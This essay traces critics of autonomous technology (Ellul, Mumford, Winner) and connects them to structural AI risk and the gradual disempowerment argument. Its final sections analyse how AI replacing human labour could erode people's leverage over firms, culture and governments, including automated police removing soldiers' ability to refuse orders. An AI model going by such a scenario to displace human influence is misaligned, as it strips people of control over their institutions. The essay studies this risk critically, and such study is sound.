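# What theories of autonomous technology anticipated about structural AI risk

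## Who were the critics of autonomous technology, and what did they claim?

Autonomous technology is the idea that technological change follows its own course, outside the control of the people who carry it out. Its best-known proponents, who wrote between the 1950s and the 1970s, were the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the American critic Lewis Mumford and, more cautiously, the American political theorist Langdon Winner. They were concerned mainly with factories, armies, ministries and laboratories rather than rebellious machines, and they claimed that the people doing their jobs in these institutions could no longer steer the system as a whole.

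Since the 2010s, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have made a similar claim. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, distinguishes structural risk, which comes from the incentives and institutions around a technology, from the more familiar categories of accident and misuse. If two rival states each rush an untested weapon into service because each expects the other to do so, they create a structural risk even if every engineer is careful and every general means well. Gradual disempowerment, a term Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them step by step, which can happen without any AI seizing power.

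The same puzzle arises in both literatures. Engineers design the machines, managers buy them, officials license them and customers use them. If people take every step, it is odd to say that they have lost control, and odder to say that they have lost it to something they are doing themselves.

Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, defines a thing as out of control when it works against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back under them. By that standard, Heystee argues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 warning about a superintelligent machine with its own ends came late, because modern society already puts efficiency ahead of any human end. This argument seems too quick. A definition wide enough to cover both a murderous superintelligence and an over-organised society doesn't help us judge how bad either one is. Heystee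 also chose the AI worry that least resembles Ellul's. Structural risk is much closer to it, since neither requires a machine to rebel.

### Ellul and technique

Ellul (1912–1994) lived almost all his life in Bordeaux, where he taught the history and sociology of institutions. During the Depression he read Marx and found an explanation for his father's unemployment. Marx remained the main influence on his sociology even after he became a Protestant and rejected communism. The Vichy government dismissed him from his teaching post in 1940, and he then farmed and helped Jewish families reach the free zone. After the war he sat on the city council for less than a year. *Confronting the Technological Society*, published in The New Atlantis, recounts that this experience persuaded him that politicians are powerless against bureaucracy.

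Ellul's book *La Technique* came out in 1954, and French readers all but ignored it. The novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to John Wilkinson, whose English translation appeared in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. In 1962, Ellul had sent a summary of the argument to a conference on technology in Santa Barbara, California. Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar of literature, agreed with much of it but complained that Ellul made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought the central concept too broad. Both complaints have merit, and both start from what Ellul meant by "technique".

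*The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964) uses "technique" to mean all the methods, "in every field of human activity", that people have arrived at by reason and that are absolutely efficient for their stage of development. Technique includes machines such as lathes, but also filing systems, training courses and advertising campaigns. Ellul treated propaganda, vocational guidance, medicine, amusement and sport separately. The idea is close to what the German sociologist Max Weber had called rationalisation, the spread of calculation and formal rules into one part of life after another.

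People have always had techniques in a looser sense, such as a regular method for striking a spark from flint. But before the eighteenth century these methods covered narrow areas of life, each society had only a few, hardly anybody tried to perfect them, and they spread slowly. People could therefore fit them into a life they had shaped on other grounds. Ellul thought this changed around 1800, when five conditions coincided: a long accumulation of technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society flexible enough to rearrange, and a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities. He did not think this coincidence was destined, so his determinism, such as it is, begins only after technique has taken hold.

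Ellul listed eight traits of modern technique but considered two of them, rationality and artificiality, too familiar to need discussion. The argument about control depends on three of the other six.

Ellul used "automatism" to mean the disappearance of choice between methods. Once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, they have nothing left to decide, any more than they decide whether four is greater than three. He described the person in this position as a mere "device for recording effects and results". Quantitative finance, which The New Atlantis gives as a modern instance of technique, illustrates this. When a firm's model has ranked two trades by expected profit, a trader who prefers the lower one is making an error, and everyone involved, including the trader, will see it as one.

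An obvious objection is that efficiency is always efficiency at something. The trader's model can rank the trades only because somebody has decided that profit is what counts. Ellul answered that people stop paying attention to that decision. He wrote that ends seem to disappear "as a result of the magnitude of the very means at our disposal". Standardised testing in American schools is a fair example. Once the tests are in place, teachers, officials and publishers all work on raising scores, and they stop discussing what the schooling was for. Winner later called this adjustment of human ends to fit the available means "reverse adaptation".

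Self-augmentation is unplanned technical growth. Each technical advance supplies materials for others and creates problems that only further techniques can solve, so both advances and technicians multiply. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026) illustrates this with the car. Car makers drove improvements in mass production, materials science, logistics and precision engineering. Cars also caused pollution, congestion and sprawl, which engineers and planners then worked on. This sequence could unfold without anyone wanting all of it, as long as someone at each step had a problem and a method for addressing it.

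The book is known mainly for claiming that technique is autonomous, by which Ellul meant that no outside consideration, whether economic, political or moral, determines how it develops. The New Atlantis judges automation to be his clearest example. Ellul argued that engineers showed automation was possible, that this possibility was enough to set it going, and that the apparent reasons for adopting it, profit for industrialists and victory for generals, came afterwards. This claim is at least partly factual. If Ellul was right, firms should have automated before it was profitable, and governments should have funded machines they had no use for yet. The computer is a difficult case for him because, as Elwell points out, the Allied armies' need for ballistic calculations for their artillery in the Second World War drove its early development. Elwell also thinks that Ellul generally plays down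 how much governments and companies do to stimulate invention.

Ellul writes of technique requiring, allowing and tolerating things, which Heystee warns he did not mean literally, since technique exists only where people practise it or machines carry it out. On that reading, Ellul's claim is that engineers, managers and officials all judge by what works best, and none of them has the standing to apply a different test to techniques as a whole. He conceded that people govern particular techniques all the time, such as when they build roads or print newspapers, but denied that anybody governs the whole.

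Ellul opens his last chapter by declaring it "vanity to pretend" that technology "can be checked or guided". He rejects two remedies that technicians had proposed because each, he argues, is simply more technique. The first was to build new instruments that would stand between people and their technical surroundings. His best example was the "thinking machines" of the day, which he classed as techniques of the second degree, meaning techniques for mastering earlier ones. The second was to study scientifically what human beings need, so that planners could calculate which ends technology should serve.

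Piel's complaint about breadth applies here. If technique includes every effective method, then any effective method of controlling technique is itself technique. The conclusion that nothing outside technique can control it then follows from the definition, without any sociology. A narrower worry, that the people who try to restrain a technical system tend to adopt its measures of success, survives this objection and can be checked against cases.

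### Mumford and the megamachine

Mumford (1895–1990) was an architecture critic and historian of cities who belonged to no school. His *Technics and Civilization* (1934) was fairly hopeful about machines. During the Second World War, his son died on the Italian front and the United States dropped two atomic bombs. By 1959 Mumford was dismissing the book as a museum piece, as Loeb reports in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*.

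*Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964) argues that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small-scale and directed by the craftsman or farmer who uses it. Authoritarian technics is centralised and immensely powerful, but unstable. Mumford thought it began around the fourth millennium BC and that its first great product was a machine made of people.

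In *The First Megamachine* (1966), Mumford insisted that the gangs who built the Great Pyramid were literally a machine, which he called the megamachine. He borrowed a standard engineering definition of a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with a specialised function, that works under human control to transmit motion and perform work. The gangs had levers, ramps and sledges, but no wheel, pulley or screw. They raised a structure 755 feet along each side, with sides that differ in length by less than eight inches, and roofed the burial chamber with a fifty-ton slab. Mumford estimated the workforce at a hundred thousand men, equivalent to about ten thousand horsepower.

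To direct a crowd of that size, the king needed what Mumford called transmission gear, which carried commands from the palace to the man on the rope without distortion. Priests supplied organised knowledge, such as the astronomy used to align the pyramid with the points of the compass, and kept it secret. Scribes, stewards and gang bosses passed the orders down. Mumford says this bureaucracy "originates nothing". By this he meant that its job was to pass orders on unchanged, so an official who added local knowledge or pity to an order had failed at it. He counted the bureaucracy as a third human machine, alongside the army and the labour force.

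The whole apparatus was frail because its parts were people, and it held together only while they believed in the king. When defeat or scepticism broke that belief, they left. Mumford also described these human parts as "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient", with purposes that did not always match those of the system. He thought that in his own century, automation and what he called cybernetic direction had freed the new authoritarian technics from depending on people who might refuse. In the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine* (1970), he went further and gave the king's place to a "Central Computer".

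Mumford gave two answers, hard to reconcile, to the question of who controls the modern megamachine. In 1964 he wrote that the centre of authority "now lies in the system itself", and that even the scientists and managers at the top cannot get out of the organisation they invented. But in a letter that Loeb quotes, he feared that the computer would put everyone's life in the hands of "those who control the system". Only the 1964 essay describes people in general losing control, which is what needs explaining; the letter describes tyrants with better equipment. Anyone who cites Mumford as a forerunner of structural risk therefore has to rely on the essay and play down the letter.

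Mumford was more consistent about why people put up with the system. Ancient kings had ruled by force, he argued, but modern technics had gained a hold on everybody through a single democratic principle, that every member of society should have a share in its goods. He called this bargain "a magnificent bribe" in the 1964 essay and the "megatechnic bribe" in the 1970 book. Each person may claim food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities once available only to a few. In return, each person must ask for nothing that the system does not provide, and must take what it does provide in the amounts it requires.

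Mumford thought the goods were real, which makes his idea stronger, because a bribe works when the person taking it wants what is on offer. Ellul had a gloomier version, in which a worker comes home exhausted from a job he finds meaningless and escapes for two hours into the life of a film hero. Ellul's worker forgets his situation, whereas Mumford's citizen could consider the bargain soberly and still accept. That makes the bribe harder to refuse and also harder to condemn, since it is not obvious that a person who trades some independence for medicine and a warm house has made a mistake. Mumford's argument therefore has to rest on the later stages, when the alternatives have gone. He held that someone who has opted for the system has no further choice.

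Still, he presented this as a warning. Loeb quotes him as saying that such a future, "though possible, is not determined", and that he hoped his tombstone would call him an absolute fool whose predictions had all failed.

### Winner and the separate claims

Other writers of the 1960s took up the same theme. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that advanced industrial society weakens opposition by satisfying needs that it has created. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The New Industrial State* (1967) that modern technology requires so much capital, time and specialised knowledge that power in large firms passes from the owners to the experts who do the planning.

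Winner (1977) organized this literature and asked what it amounted to. *Autonomous Technology* is a study of technology out of control as a theme in political thought. Winner traces his subject to a speech given on the steps of Sproul Hall in December 1964, when he was a student at Berkeley. The speaker told the crowd to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. Winner also traces the subject to a contradiction he later noticed in the speech, that people must sometimes fight institutions for which they also have considerable affection. He took the theme seriously without accepting any one author's claims on trust.

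Winner thought the vocabulary was part of the trouble. The 1909 edition of *Webster's* dictionary defined "technology" as the science of the industrial arts. The 1961 edition defined it as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. Winner found even this too narrow, because people were by then using the word for tools, organisations, methods, systems, and all of these together. Someone who says that technology is out of control may have any of these in mind.

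He was also impatient with his fellow social scientists. He complained that in study after study they showed that some invention had caused some social change, announced that the invention could do astounding good or evil, and left mankind to decide which. "Poor mankind", he wrote, was still left holding the bag. Saying that mankind will decide assumes that some group of people is in a position to decide, which the critics had denied.

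His second chapter treats technological evolution, technological determinism and technological drift under separate headings. These are different claims, and the critics and their opponents often conflate them, so the distinction is worth keeping.

One claim is that technology develops by its own logic, with each invention preparing the way for the next and people's wants making little difference to the order or the outcome. Ellul's self-augmentation is an example. A second claim is that technology shapes society. When builders put workers' housing around factories and planners then lay out streets for the traffic, the machines have changed how people live, whatever the reasons for adopting them. The third claim is that technology escapes control, meaning that people cannot steer its development or effects as they prefer, either individually or through their institutions.

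None of these claims implies the others. Technology can shape society and remain under control, as when city councillors argue over whether to build a tramway or a motorway because they know the choice will shape the city. Invention might also follow a fixed order while governments kept the power to halt it at any stage. And control can fail even where invention has no logic of its own. Elwell draws an example from the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's work on early printing. By 1500 every major European city had at least one print shop. The church, the state, scholars and merchants all used the press for their own purposes, and printers with debts to pay kept looking for new customers, including radicals with seditious pamphlets. The result destabilised Europe, and none of these customers could have stopped it, even though no inner law of printing was driving them.

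Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and that it shapes society. Hard determinism holds that people have no real choice, because the current state of technology determines which inventions come next, and those inventions determine the form society takes. Soft determinism holds that technology pushes strongly in some directions but that people can still choose among responses, delay or refuse, though these choices often have drawbacks. The soft version is easier to defend, but it can be weakened until it claims only that technology matters, which nobody denies.

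Ellul usually writes like a hard determinist, although his account of how technique arose depends on a coincidence and he granted that people still make some choices. Mumford is a soft determinist. He thought the megamachine drew much of its strength from the "myth" of his title, the belief that the machine was irresistible and, for anyone who did not oppose it, ultimately beneficial. If he is right, belief in hard determinism helps keep the megamachine running, because people who are sure they cannot stop it do not try.

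## How did Winner think human goals come to fit the machinery?

In Winner's account, people lose control of technology while still making choices, because their goals have changed to suit the equipment and organisations they already have. He calls this reverse adaptation. It can happen even if people don't believe the machine is irresistible. He compares the situation to a car that still has a driver, but one who no longer relates to the car as a person does to a tool.

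The sociologist Robert K. Merton had already said that technique "transforms ends into means" and makes know-how valuable for its own sake (quoted by Mars Hill Audio alongside an excerpt from Winner's book). Winner tried to explain how this happens, first among individuals and then in very large organisations.

### Users and consumers

Winner began with the ordinary picture of tool use, in which a person starts with a goal, chooses the means, does the work, and checks the result against the goal. A woman who wants a shelf, for example, decides where it should go, compares brackets, drills the holes in the usual way, and judges the job by whether the shelf holds her books. Winner thought this sequence was the exception in practice. In a large technical system, hardly anyone follows the process from start to finish.

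Most people encounter a large technical system only at the last stage. Someone who switches on a lamp did not decide what the power station was for, had no say in its design or in the alternatives to it, and does not help run it. Winner reserved the word "use" for the whole sequence and called the consumer's part "utilization", the acceptance and enjoyment of what a technical process produces. In a note he granted that talk of using large systems is not nonsense, but he thought it mostly a bad habit that leaves the speaker helpless.

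Winner aims this distinction at people who say technology is neutral and everything depends on how we use it. If almost nobody uses the electricity grid in the full sense, almost nobody can follow the advice to use it wisely. Winner probably portrays consumers as too passive, though. They can refuse to buy, and producers care about that a great deal, as his own later argument assumes.

Winner located the first kind of reverse adaptation in the middle of a system, among the people who work there. Their jobs require speed, accuracy and measurable output, and they start to apply the same standards to leisure, learning and conversation. His example was the fashion for speed-reading courses, which measure reading by how much information a person takes in per minute. He noted that Nietzsche had instead advised readers to go for a walk and think.

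For the psychology, Winner relied on Kenneth Keniston, who had studied alienated young Americans and described a "technological ego", a habit of problem-solving and self-control so dominant that play and fantasy take second place. Alienated youth are an odd sample for generalising about everyone else. Winner found it unsurprising that work standards spread into the rest of life and thought resisting this might take "heroic efforts", but he did not claim that the spread was necessary.

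In Winner's second mechanism, which does not depend on anyone's personality, institutions can arrange decisions so that only questions of method affect the outcome. For example, a planning committee's table may compare three routes for a road by cost and journey time but have no column for whether to build the road at all.

### Cars, telephones and test scores

People come to define a general end, such as health, comfort or mobility, by the technique they use to pursue it. A wish to move about becomes a wish for a car, a need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service, and a need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket.

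The narrower want commits a person to more than the general one did. A person who needs a telephone also needs a national network, and so has a reason to support its upkeep and extension. Winner wrote that he voted for the whole of Consolidated Edison, New York's power company, every time he switched on his electric typewriter.

This can happen without anyone being deceived. Someone who lives miles from the nearest bus stop really does need a car. Winner wrote more bluntly in 1993 that a new system "simply will not work unless human behavior changes to suit its form and processes" (quoted in Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026, *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*). The paper also cites a 1983 essay in which he allowed that the influence runs both ways. People bring old habits to new machines, he wrote, which is why programmers had computers greet their users with "Hello".

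Measurement narrows goals further. To find out how well one technique is working, people need another technique to measure it, and every measure misses something. Winner's example was the College Board, which runs the SAT, a test many American universities use for admissions. Its exams could record only what a student could show by pencilling in squares over four hours. He wrote that final-year pupils often spent most of their time practising for these exams, and that people worried basic writing skills were decaying because the exams did not measure writing.

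His evidence was a newspaper report of January 1976, in which Albert Sims, a vice-president of the College Board, passed on a warning from teachers that schools would not value writing unless the Board tested it. That is thin support, since Sims was relaying other people's predictions. But alarm about students' writing was widespread. Time's *Bonehead English* described Berkeley students who had earned good marks at school and were appalled to find that they could not write to university standards. It also reported the College Board's response, a new 50-question test of written English.

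The Board's later statements are better evidence. Education Week (1988) reported that a Board panel wanted an essay in the SAT because it would send schools "a very strong message" about writing, though the Board denied that it aimed to influence the curriculum. By the time the essay was added in 2005, the Board's president, Gaston Caperton, had dropped the denial, telling Education Week (2005) that the test should "drive a better education system".

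Richard Noeth and Jennifer Kobrin then surveyed English teachers for the Board, and 4,922 completed the questionnaire. *Writing Changes in the Nation's K–12 Education System* (2007) reports that about three-fifths of them thought the new section had played some part in changing how schools taught writing, and that three-fifths had used SAT-style essays and scoring guides in class. The exact figures deserve little weight, because only 9 percent of the teachers contacted finished the survey and the Board was assessing its own product. Still, teachers' reports that the test influenced teaching fit Winner's account well. So does a complaint in the Los Angeles Times, *New SAT* (2005), that the essay would encourage pupils to put form above content and to mistake quantity for quality.

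But Winner also wrote that techniques of measurement become "purely self-fulfilling", and the same history counts against that. Teachers and officials noticed that the test left out something they cared about, and they changed it. The Board has since withdrawn the essay, which had become optional. A former Board official objected that the Board's own research showed the essay helped disadvantaged applicants, according to The Hechinger Report's *College Board research at odds with axing SAT essay*. Schools adapted to the measure, but people outside the classroom could still change it, whether or not they improved it.

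### Why planners want control over purposes

Winner looked to organisations on the scale of the electricity supply or the aerospace industry for examples of a system that has escaped human direction. Commuters who want cars and pupils who practise for tests do not amount to such a system.

Winner's argument starts from size and interdependence. A car factory stops if the power fails or the steel does not arrive, so its managers can promise a result only if they can guarantee what the factory depends on. They therefore plan, which for Winner meant combining anticipation with control. If something outside the organisation could upset the plan, they have a reason to bring it inside. If they cannot plan, the enterprise fails at its task, and in the worst case the whole interconnected system breaks down. The public shares this fear because people imagine the alternative as going "backward". Winner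 admitted that he thought this way too, and complained that nobody ever thinks of moving "upward and to the right".

The enterprise depends on outsiders for its purposes, as it does for its steel and electricity. These purposes come from customers, voters and legislators, who may change their minds. A purpose that guided the original engineers can later stand in the way of growth. A public that keeps setting new purposes can disrupt a ten-year plan as much as an unreliable supplier can, so managers have the same reason to control purposes as to secure their steel. Winner hypothesizes that past a certain level of development, freely chosen and strongly asserted purposes are "a luxury that can no longer be permitted".

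This improves on Ellul's argument, which depends on people ceasing to think about ends, because Winner's managers may think about them constantly. The weak point in Winner's argument is that planners who dread uncertainty can want to control their customers and their legislature without being able to. A firm can also cope with customers who change their minds by holding stocks, keeping spare capacity or making several products, so control is not the only answer to uncertainty.

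### Five patterns

Winner described five patterns to argue that large organisations do gain this control. He wrote of "the system" deciding and fearing things, but he specified that he meant a large aggregate with human beings "fully present, acting, and thinking". The examples are easier to judge when described in terms of the people involved.

Winner followed Galbraith in arguing that firms control the markets that should discipline them. Galbraith had described three methods. A firm can buy its supplier or its sales outlet, so that a negotiation over price becomes a transfer between departments. It can grow until smaller firms have to accept its terms. Or it can sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance, ideally with the government. Galbraith's examples were General Motors, U.S. Steel and General Electric. Winner did not review them because he considered the matter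 "part of modern folklore" by then, but a claim accepted on that basis is worth checking.

They also gain influence over the politicians and officials who are supposed to regulate them. Winner pointed to the railways, oil companies, food and drug producers and public utilities. Standard Oil had spent millions fighting laws against pollution, and the Food and Drug Administration regularly let food companies use untested additives. He thought the best examples were public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which could more or less write its own orders. He claimed only that regulation failed in this way often enough for people to consider it normal, not that it always did.

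In the third pattern, an organisation that has done what it was set up to do looks for new goals to keep itself going, whereas on the tool picture society would retire it or give it a new job. After NASA had landed men on the moon, its managers proposed a space shuttle, expeditions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, colonies in space, and aircraft that could take off vertically or from very short runways. Winner joked that funds once sought for reaching the unknown would now fly businessmen from Daly City to Lake Tahoe. He heard the same argument behind every proposal, that the nation must not break up the aerospace team. In the military version, the argument rested on local economies. The country might not need another bomber, but the manufacturer needed the contract and Los Angeles or Seattle needed the manufacturer, so the bomber became a national need.

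In Winner's fourth pattern, companies use advertising, product design and psychological research to make people want what the factories are ready to produce. This challenges a possible defence of the tool picture, that people's basic needs, at least, remain their own. Some Marxists called the resulting needs false, but Winner refused to. A man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener does feel that need, but it is not independent of the company that sells the opener. Winner accepted that wants have always depended on what a society can make, but he argued that deliberate, well-planned stimulation of wants had become far more extensive than in any earlier period. He offered no measurements for this claim about degree.

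Finally, when growth slows, managers find a threat or a shortage that only more growth can solve. Winner wrote that the Department of Defense kept several threats in preparation, so that if Congress lost interest in new weapons, intelligence would reveal a convenient "gap". This worked best when military planners on two continents could each cite the other. His example of a shortage was the energy crises of the 1970s. He did not accuse the companies of lying, and he allowed that a shortage might be real. But the companies held nearly all the information about it, so outsiders could agree that there was a shortage but were in no position to ask what kind it was or what else might be done. His favourite case, which combined two of the patterns, was that power companies were spending millions to advertise electrical luxuries while warning the public about the energy crisis.

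Winner argued that whoever is in charge of a society that depends on these systems "will be forced to take approximately the same steps" to maintain and expand them. Without that claim, reverse adaptation is mostly a new name for familiar abuses of power. A sceptic could explain every one of these examples as rich organisations looking after themselves, and monopolists and lobbyists did much the same long before anyone ran a national grid. Winner thought such explanations were incomplete because they assume that people with different interests would have acted differently.

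### What would count against it

Winner hedged more than his tone suggests. He said that the five patterns are not universal, that people sometimes do choose an end first and then look for the means, and that market demand has influenced what people invent. He saw nothing inherently wrong with reverse adaptation, only a departure from the way people describe technology to themselves. He hypothesized that it would become "increasingly important" as large systems spread.

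He also suggested a test, working out how much of the federal budget, or of consumers' yearly spending, reflects each of the two pictures, but said that running it was not his present purpose. He offers only examples picked because they fit, with no count of the cases that do not. The test would have been hard to run in any case, since the money for a space shuttle may serve both a public wish for exploration and NASA's wish to survive.

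Winner proposed a more specific prediction within the third pattern. If society considers a system important and a new purpose is crucial to the system's survival, society will support that purpose "regardless of its objective value". One clear case of society refusing such a purpose would count against this. His own list contains a candidate, the American supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped funding in 1971, six years before his book came out. A defender can always answer that the airliner was not crucial to Boeing's survival, and since Boeing did survive, no one can prove otherwise. The hypothesis is testable only if someone says beforehand which projects are crucial.

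Counting survivors avoids some of this. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, David Lewis (2002) found that 62 percent of the American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of that period. Political turnover was a main cause, as agencies were more likely to be closed when their opponents gained power. If organisations could reliably find new missions, the figure should be much lower, and if it mattered little who was in charge, turnover should not have had that effect. These findings are a problem for the loose version of Winner's hypothesis, in which any big organisation makes itself permanent. They are less relevant to the hypothesis itself, which is about technical systems that people rely on for water or electricity, because most agencies are not such systems.

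Individual closures are harder to interpret. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* compares agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Winner's notes describe as controlled by the industries it regulated, but this refutes him only if those industries wanted to keep it. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to an active network of supporters. If an arts fund with no pipelines or launch pads can survive in the same way as an aerospace programme, organised support may explain both cases, and the technology may matter less than Winner thought.

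A change of owners would provide the best evidence, since it would separate the requirements of the machinery from the interests of the people who profit from it. Winner saw this and devoted several pages to the Soviet Union. Lenin wanted workers to run the economy and technical growth to be as fast as possible, and he saw no conflict between these aims. In 1918 he called for Russia to study and teach the methods of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who analysed factory work motion by motion. By Winner's account, half a century later the Soviet state had done remarkably well at growth and military strength but had failed to give workers control, keeping the hierarchy in the factories it had taken over.

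Unlike Ellul, Winner did not infer central direction from this, and he expected large systems to resist the state. He also said it would be absurd to treat technology as the only cause, given the wars, economic crises and personalities involved. The wars are the main difficulty for his reading, because a government that expects invasion has reason to build steelworks and enforce factory discipline whatever its machines require. We therefore cannot tell from the Soviet case whether the pressure came from the machinery or from rival armies.

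## How does the gradual disempowerment argument work?

In every one of Winner's examples, the organisation still ran on people. Aerospace managers could press Congress for an unneeded bomber, but they could not build it without machinists. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud asked what would happen if managers could do without the machinists. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, a version of which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, breaks the answer into six claims:

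1. Markets, governments and other large social systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways: deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
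4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can worsen trouble in the others.
6. If several drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and may lose even the means of staying alive.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls this last outcome an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose control of its own future. The paper uses "gradual" only to contrast this process with a sudden takeover, and says the whole process might still take only a few years.

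The gradual disempowerment argument depends on AI becoming more competitive than people in almost every role they now fill. If AI did nine tenths of the tasks in a hospital and only people could do the rest, the hospital could not run without those people, and they could demand high pay. Partial automation can therefore give some workers more leverage than before. The argument concerns a later stage, when no such tasks remain, or too few to occupy more than a small part of the population.

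### Why institutions have needed people

AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions. Explicit alignment is deliberate, as when people vote, sue, join unions or take their business elsewhere. Implicit alignment happens without anyone aiming for it. A bakery owner who needs staff at four in the morning has to offer wages and conditions that somebody will accept, even if she cares only about selling bread. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit alignment because no society has ever had to do without it.

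Explicit alignment, such as through voting, also depends partly on people doing the state's work. A defeated president leaves office because clerks count the votes and judges, police officers and soldiers act on the count. If software did all those jobs, the vote would have only as much effect as the software's operators allowed.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed people. "Only" is too strong, because cotton planters in the American South needed human labour as much as any employers ever have, and they treated the people who supplied it atrociously. Being needed protects people if they can also withhold what they supply, by quitting, striking or leaving.

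Pensioners pose the opposite difficulty, since they no longer work, yet rich countries look after them fairly well. But pensioners have working relatives and vote in states staffed by workers, so we can infer little from their treatment about how a government would behave towards a population in which hardly anyone was useful to it. The claim about implicit alignment is plausible but closer to a conjecture than a finding.

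### The economy

Firms have the clearest motive to replace people. A law firm that keeps forty junior lawyers to read contracts will lose clients to a rival whose AI reads them overnight for a fraction of the fee. The rival can also run a thousand more copies of its AI next week, whereas training a thousand lawyers takes years. Kulveit and colleagues add that expectations can speed this up. Students who think AI will soon do accountancy will not spend years learning it, and employers will not pay to train them, so the human alternative gets worse as the AI improves.

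*Gradual Disempowerment* uses two figures to show how much the American economy now depends on people. Workers have received roughly 60 percent of national income for decades, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Most households live on what they earn, so if they lost their wages, they would also lose much of their influence as customers.

Suppose that households account for $70 of the $100 spent in an economy. The economy then grows tenfold, and all the growth is in trade among automated companies. Households still spend $70 and can buy as much as before, but that is now only 7 percent of the $1,000 total, so a company deciding what to make has little reason to consider them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People may live comfortably, perhaps better than they do today, while losing their say over what the economy is for.

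Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need. This could happen in the same example if the automated companies bid against households for resources such as land, water and electricity, because the companies would have more than thirteen times the households' spending power. The example doesn't specify who owns the companies, and critics have focused on that omission.

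The 60 percent figure already looks dated. American workers received 52.8 percent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the third-quarter share was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier, a drop of a little under one percentage point. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure and puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. On that measure, the United States is on course for its first year below half since records began in 1929.

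These figures are calculated differently, so they don't show that labour's share has fallen from 60 percent to 49.6. The Bureau leaves out farms, government, non-profit organisations and households, so its figure covers about 76 percent of GDP, and it assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees. The 49.6 percent figure covers the whole economy but counts only employees, so labour's share excludes all of a self-employed plumber's income. *Gradual Disempowerment* takes its figure from the Penn World Table, an international database that covers the whole economy and adjusts for self-employment in its own way.

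Comparisons within one series are safer. Popular Information's *A New Low for American Workers* reports that labour's share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 by the Bureau's measure, so it has fallen by about 11 points in 26 years. That is a large fall in a share that *Gradual Disempowerment* presented as stable. But the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). No firm then had AI that could do much office work, and economists have blamed imports, weaker unions and dominant firms as well as automation.

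American businesses have not yet stopped needing people either, though workers are getting a worse deal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hours worked rose by 0.2 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while output rose by 2.5 percent. Hourly pay fell by 0.1 percent after inflation.

Pay is only a rough guide to workers' leverage. Crane operators receive a tiny part of what a port earns, but they can close the port in a day. Implicit alignment depends on whether employers could manage without people, which official quarterly statistics don't measure.

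### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean the beliefs, stories, habits and art that people pass on. Until recently an idea could spread only through people, which loosely limited how much it could harm them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, depended on converts and dwindled to almost nothing. AI systems can now write stories, choose which ones to show, and keep people company. If they also become a large part of the audience, an idea could spread widely without benefiting its human believers.

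The old limit was very loose, though, and did not stop Chinese families from binding their daughters' feet for centuries. As long as AI companies earn money from human subscribers and advertisers, they also have to produce things that people will look at, which is some protection. The cultural part of the argument seems the weakest on its own, but it becomes stronger if people have already lost their importance as customers.

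Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In February 1917, soldiers of the Petrograd garrison mutinied after orders to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government with automated police would not have to worry about disobedience, at least while its engineers kept control of the machines.

Taxation gives the public a less dramatic form of influence over government. A government might collect $100, of which $80 comes from taxes on wages and household purchases and $20 from companies. If a tenth of the public strikes, emigrates or hides its earnings, the government loses $8. Once AI has taken over most work, the government might instead collect $10 from people and $90 from the profits of AI companies. The same tenth of the public could then cost it only $1, whereas losing a tenth of the AI companies' profits would cost it $9. The government would therefore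 have much less financial reason than before to side with residents who object to a new data centre.

In this example, people have lost a way to pressure the government between elections and to punish it if it stops holding them. They lose this even though nobody is corrupt, and even if elections continue and the government spends the entire $100 on schools and pensions.

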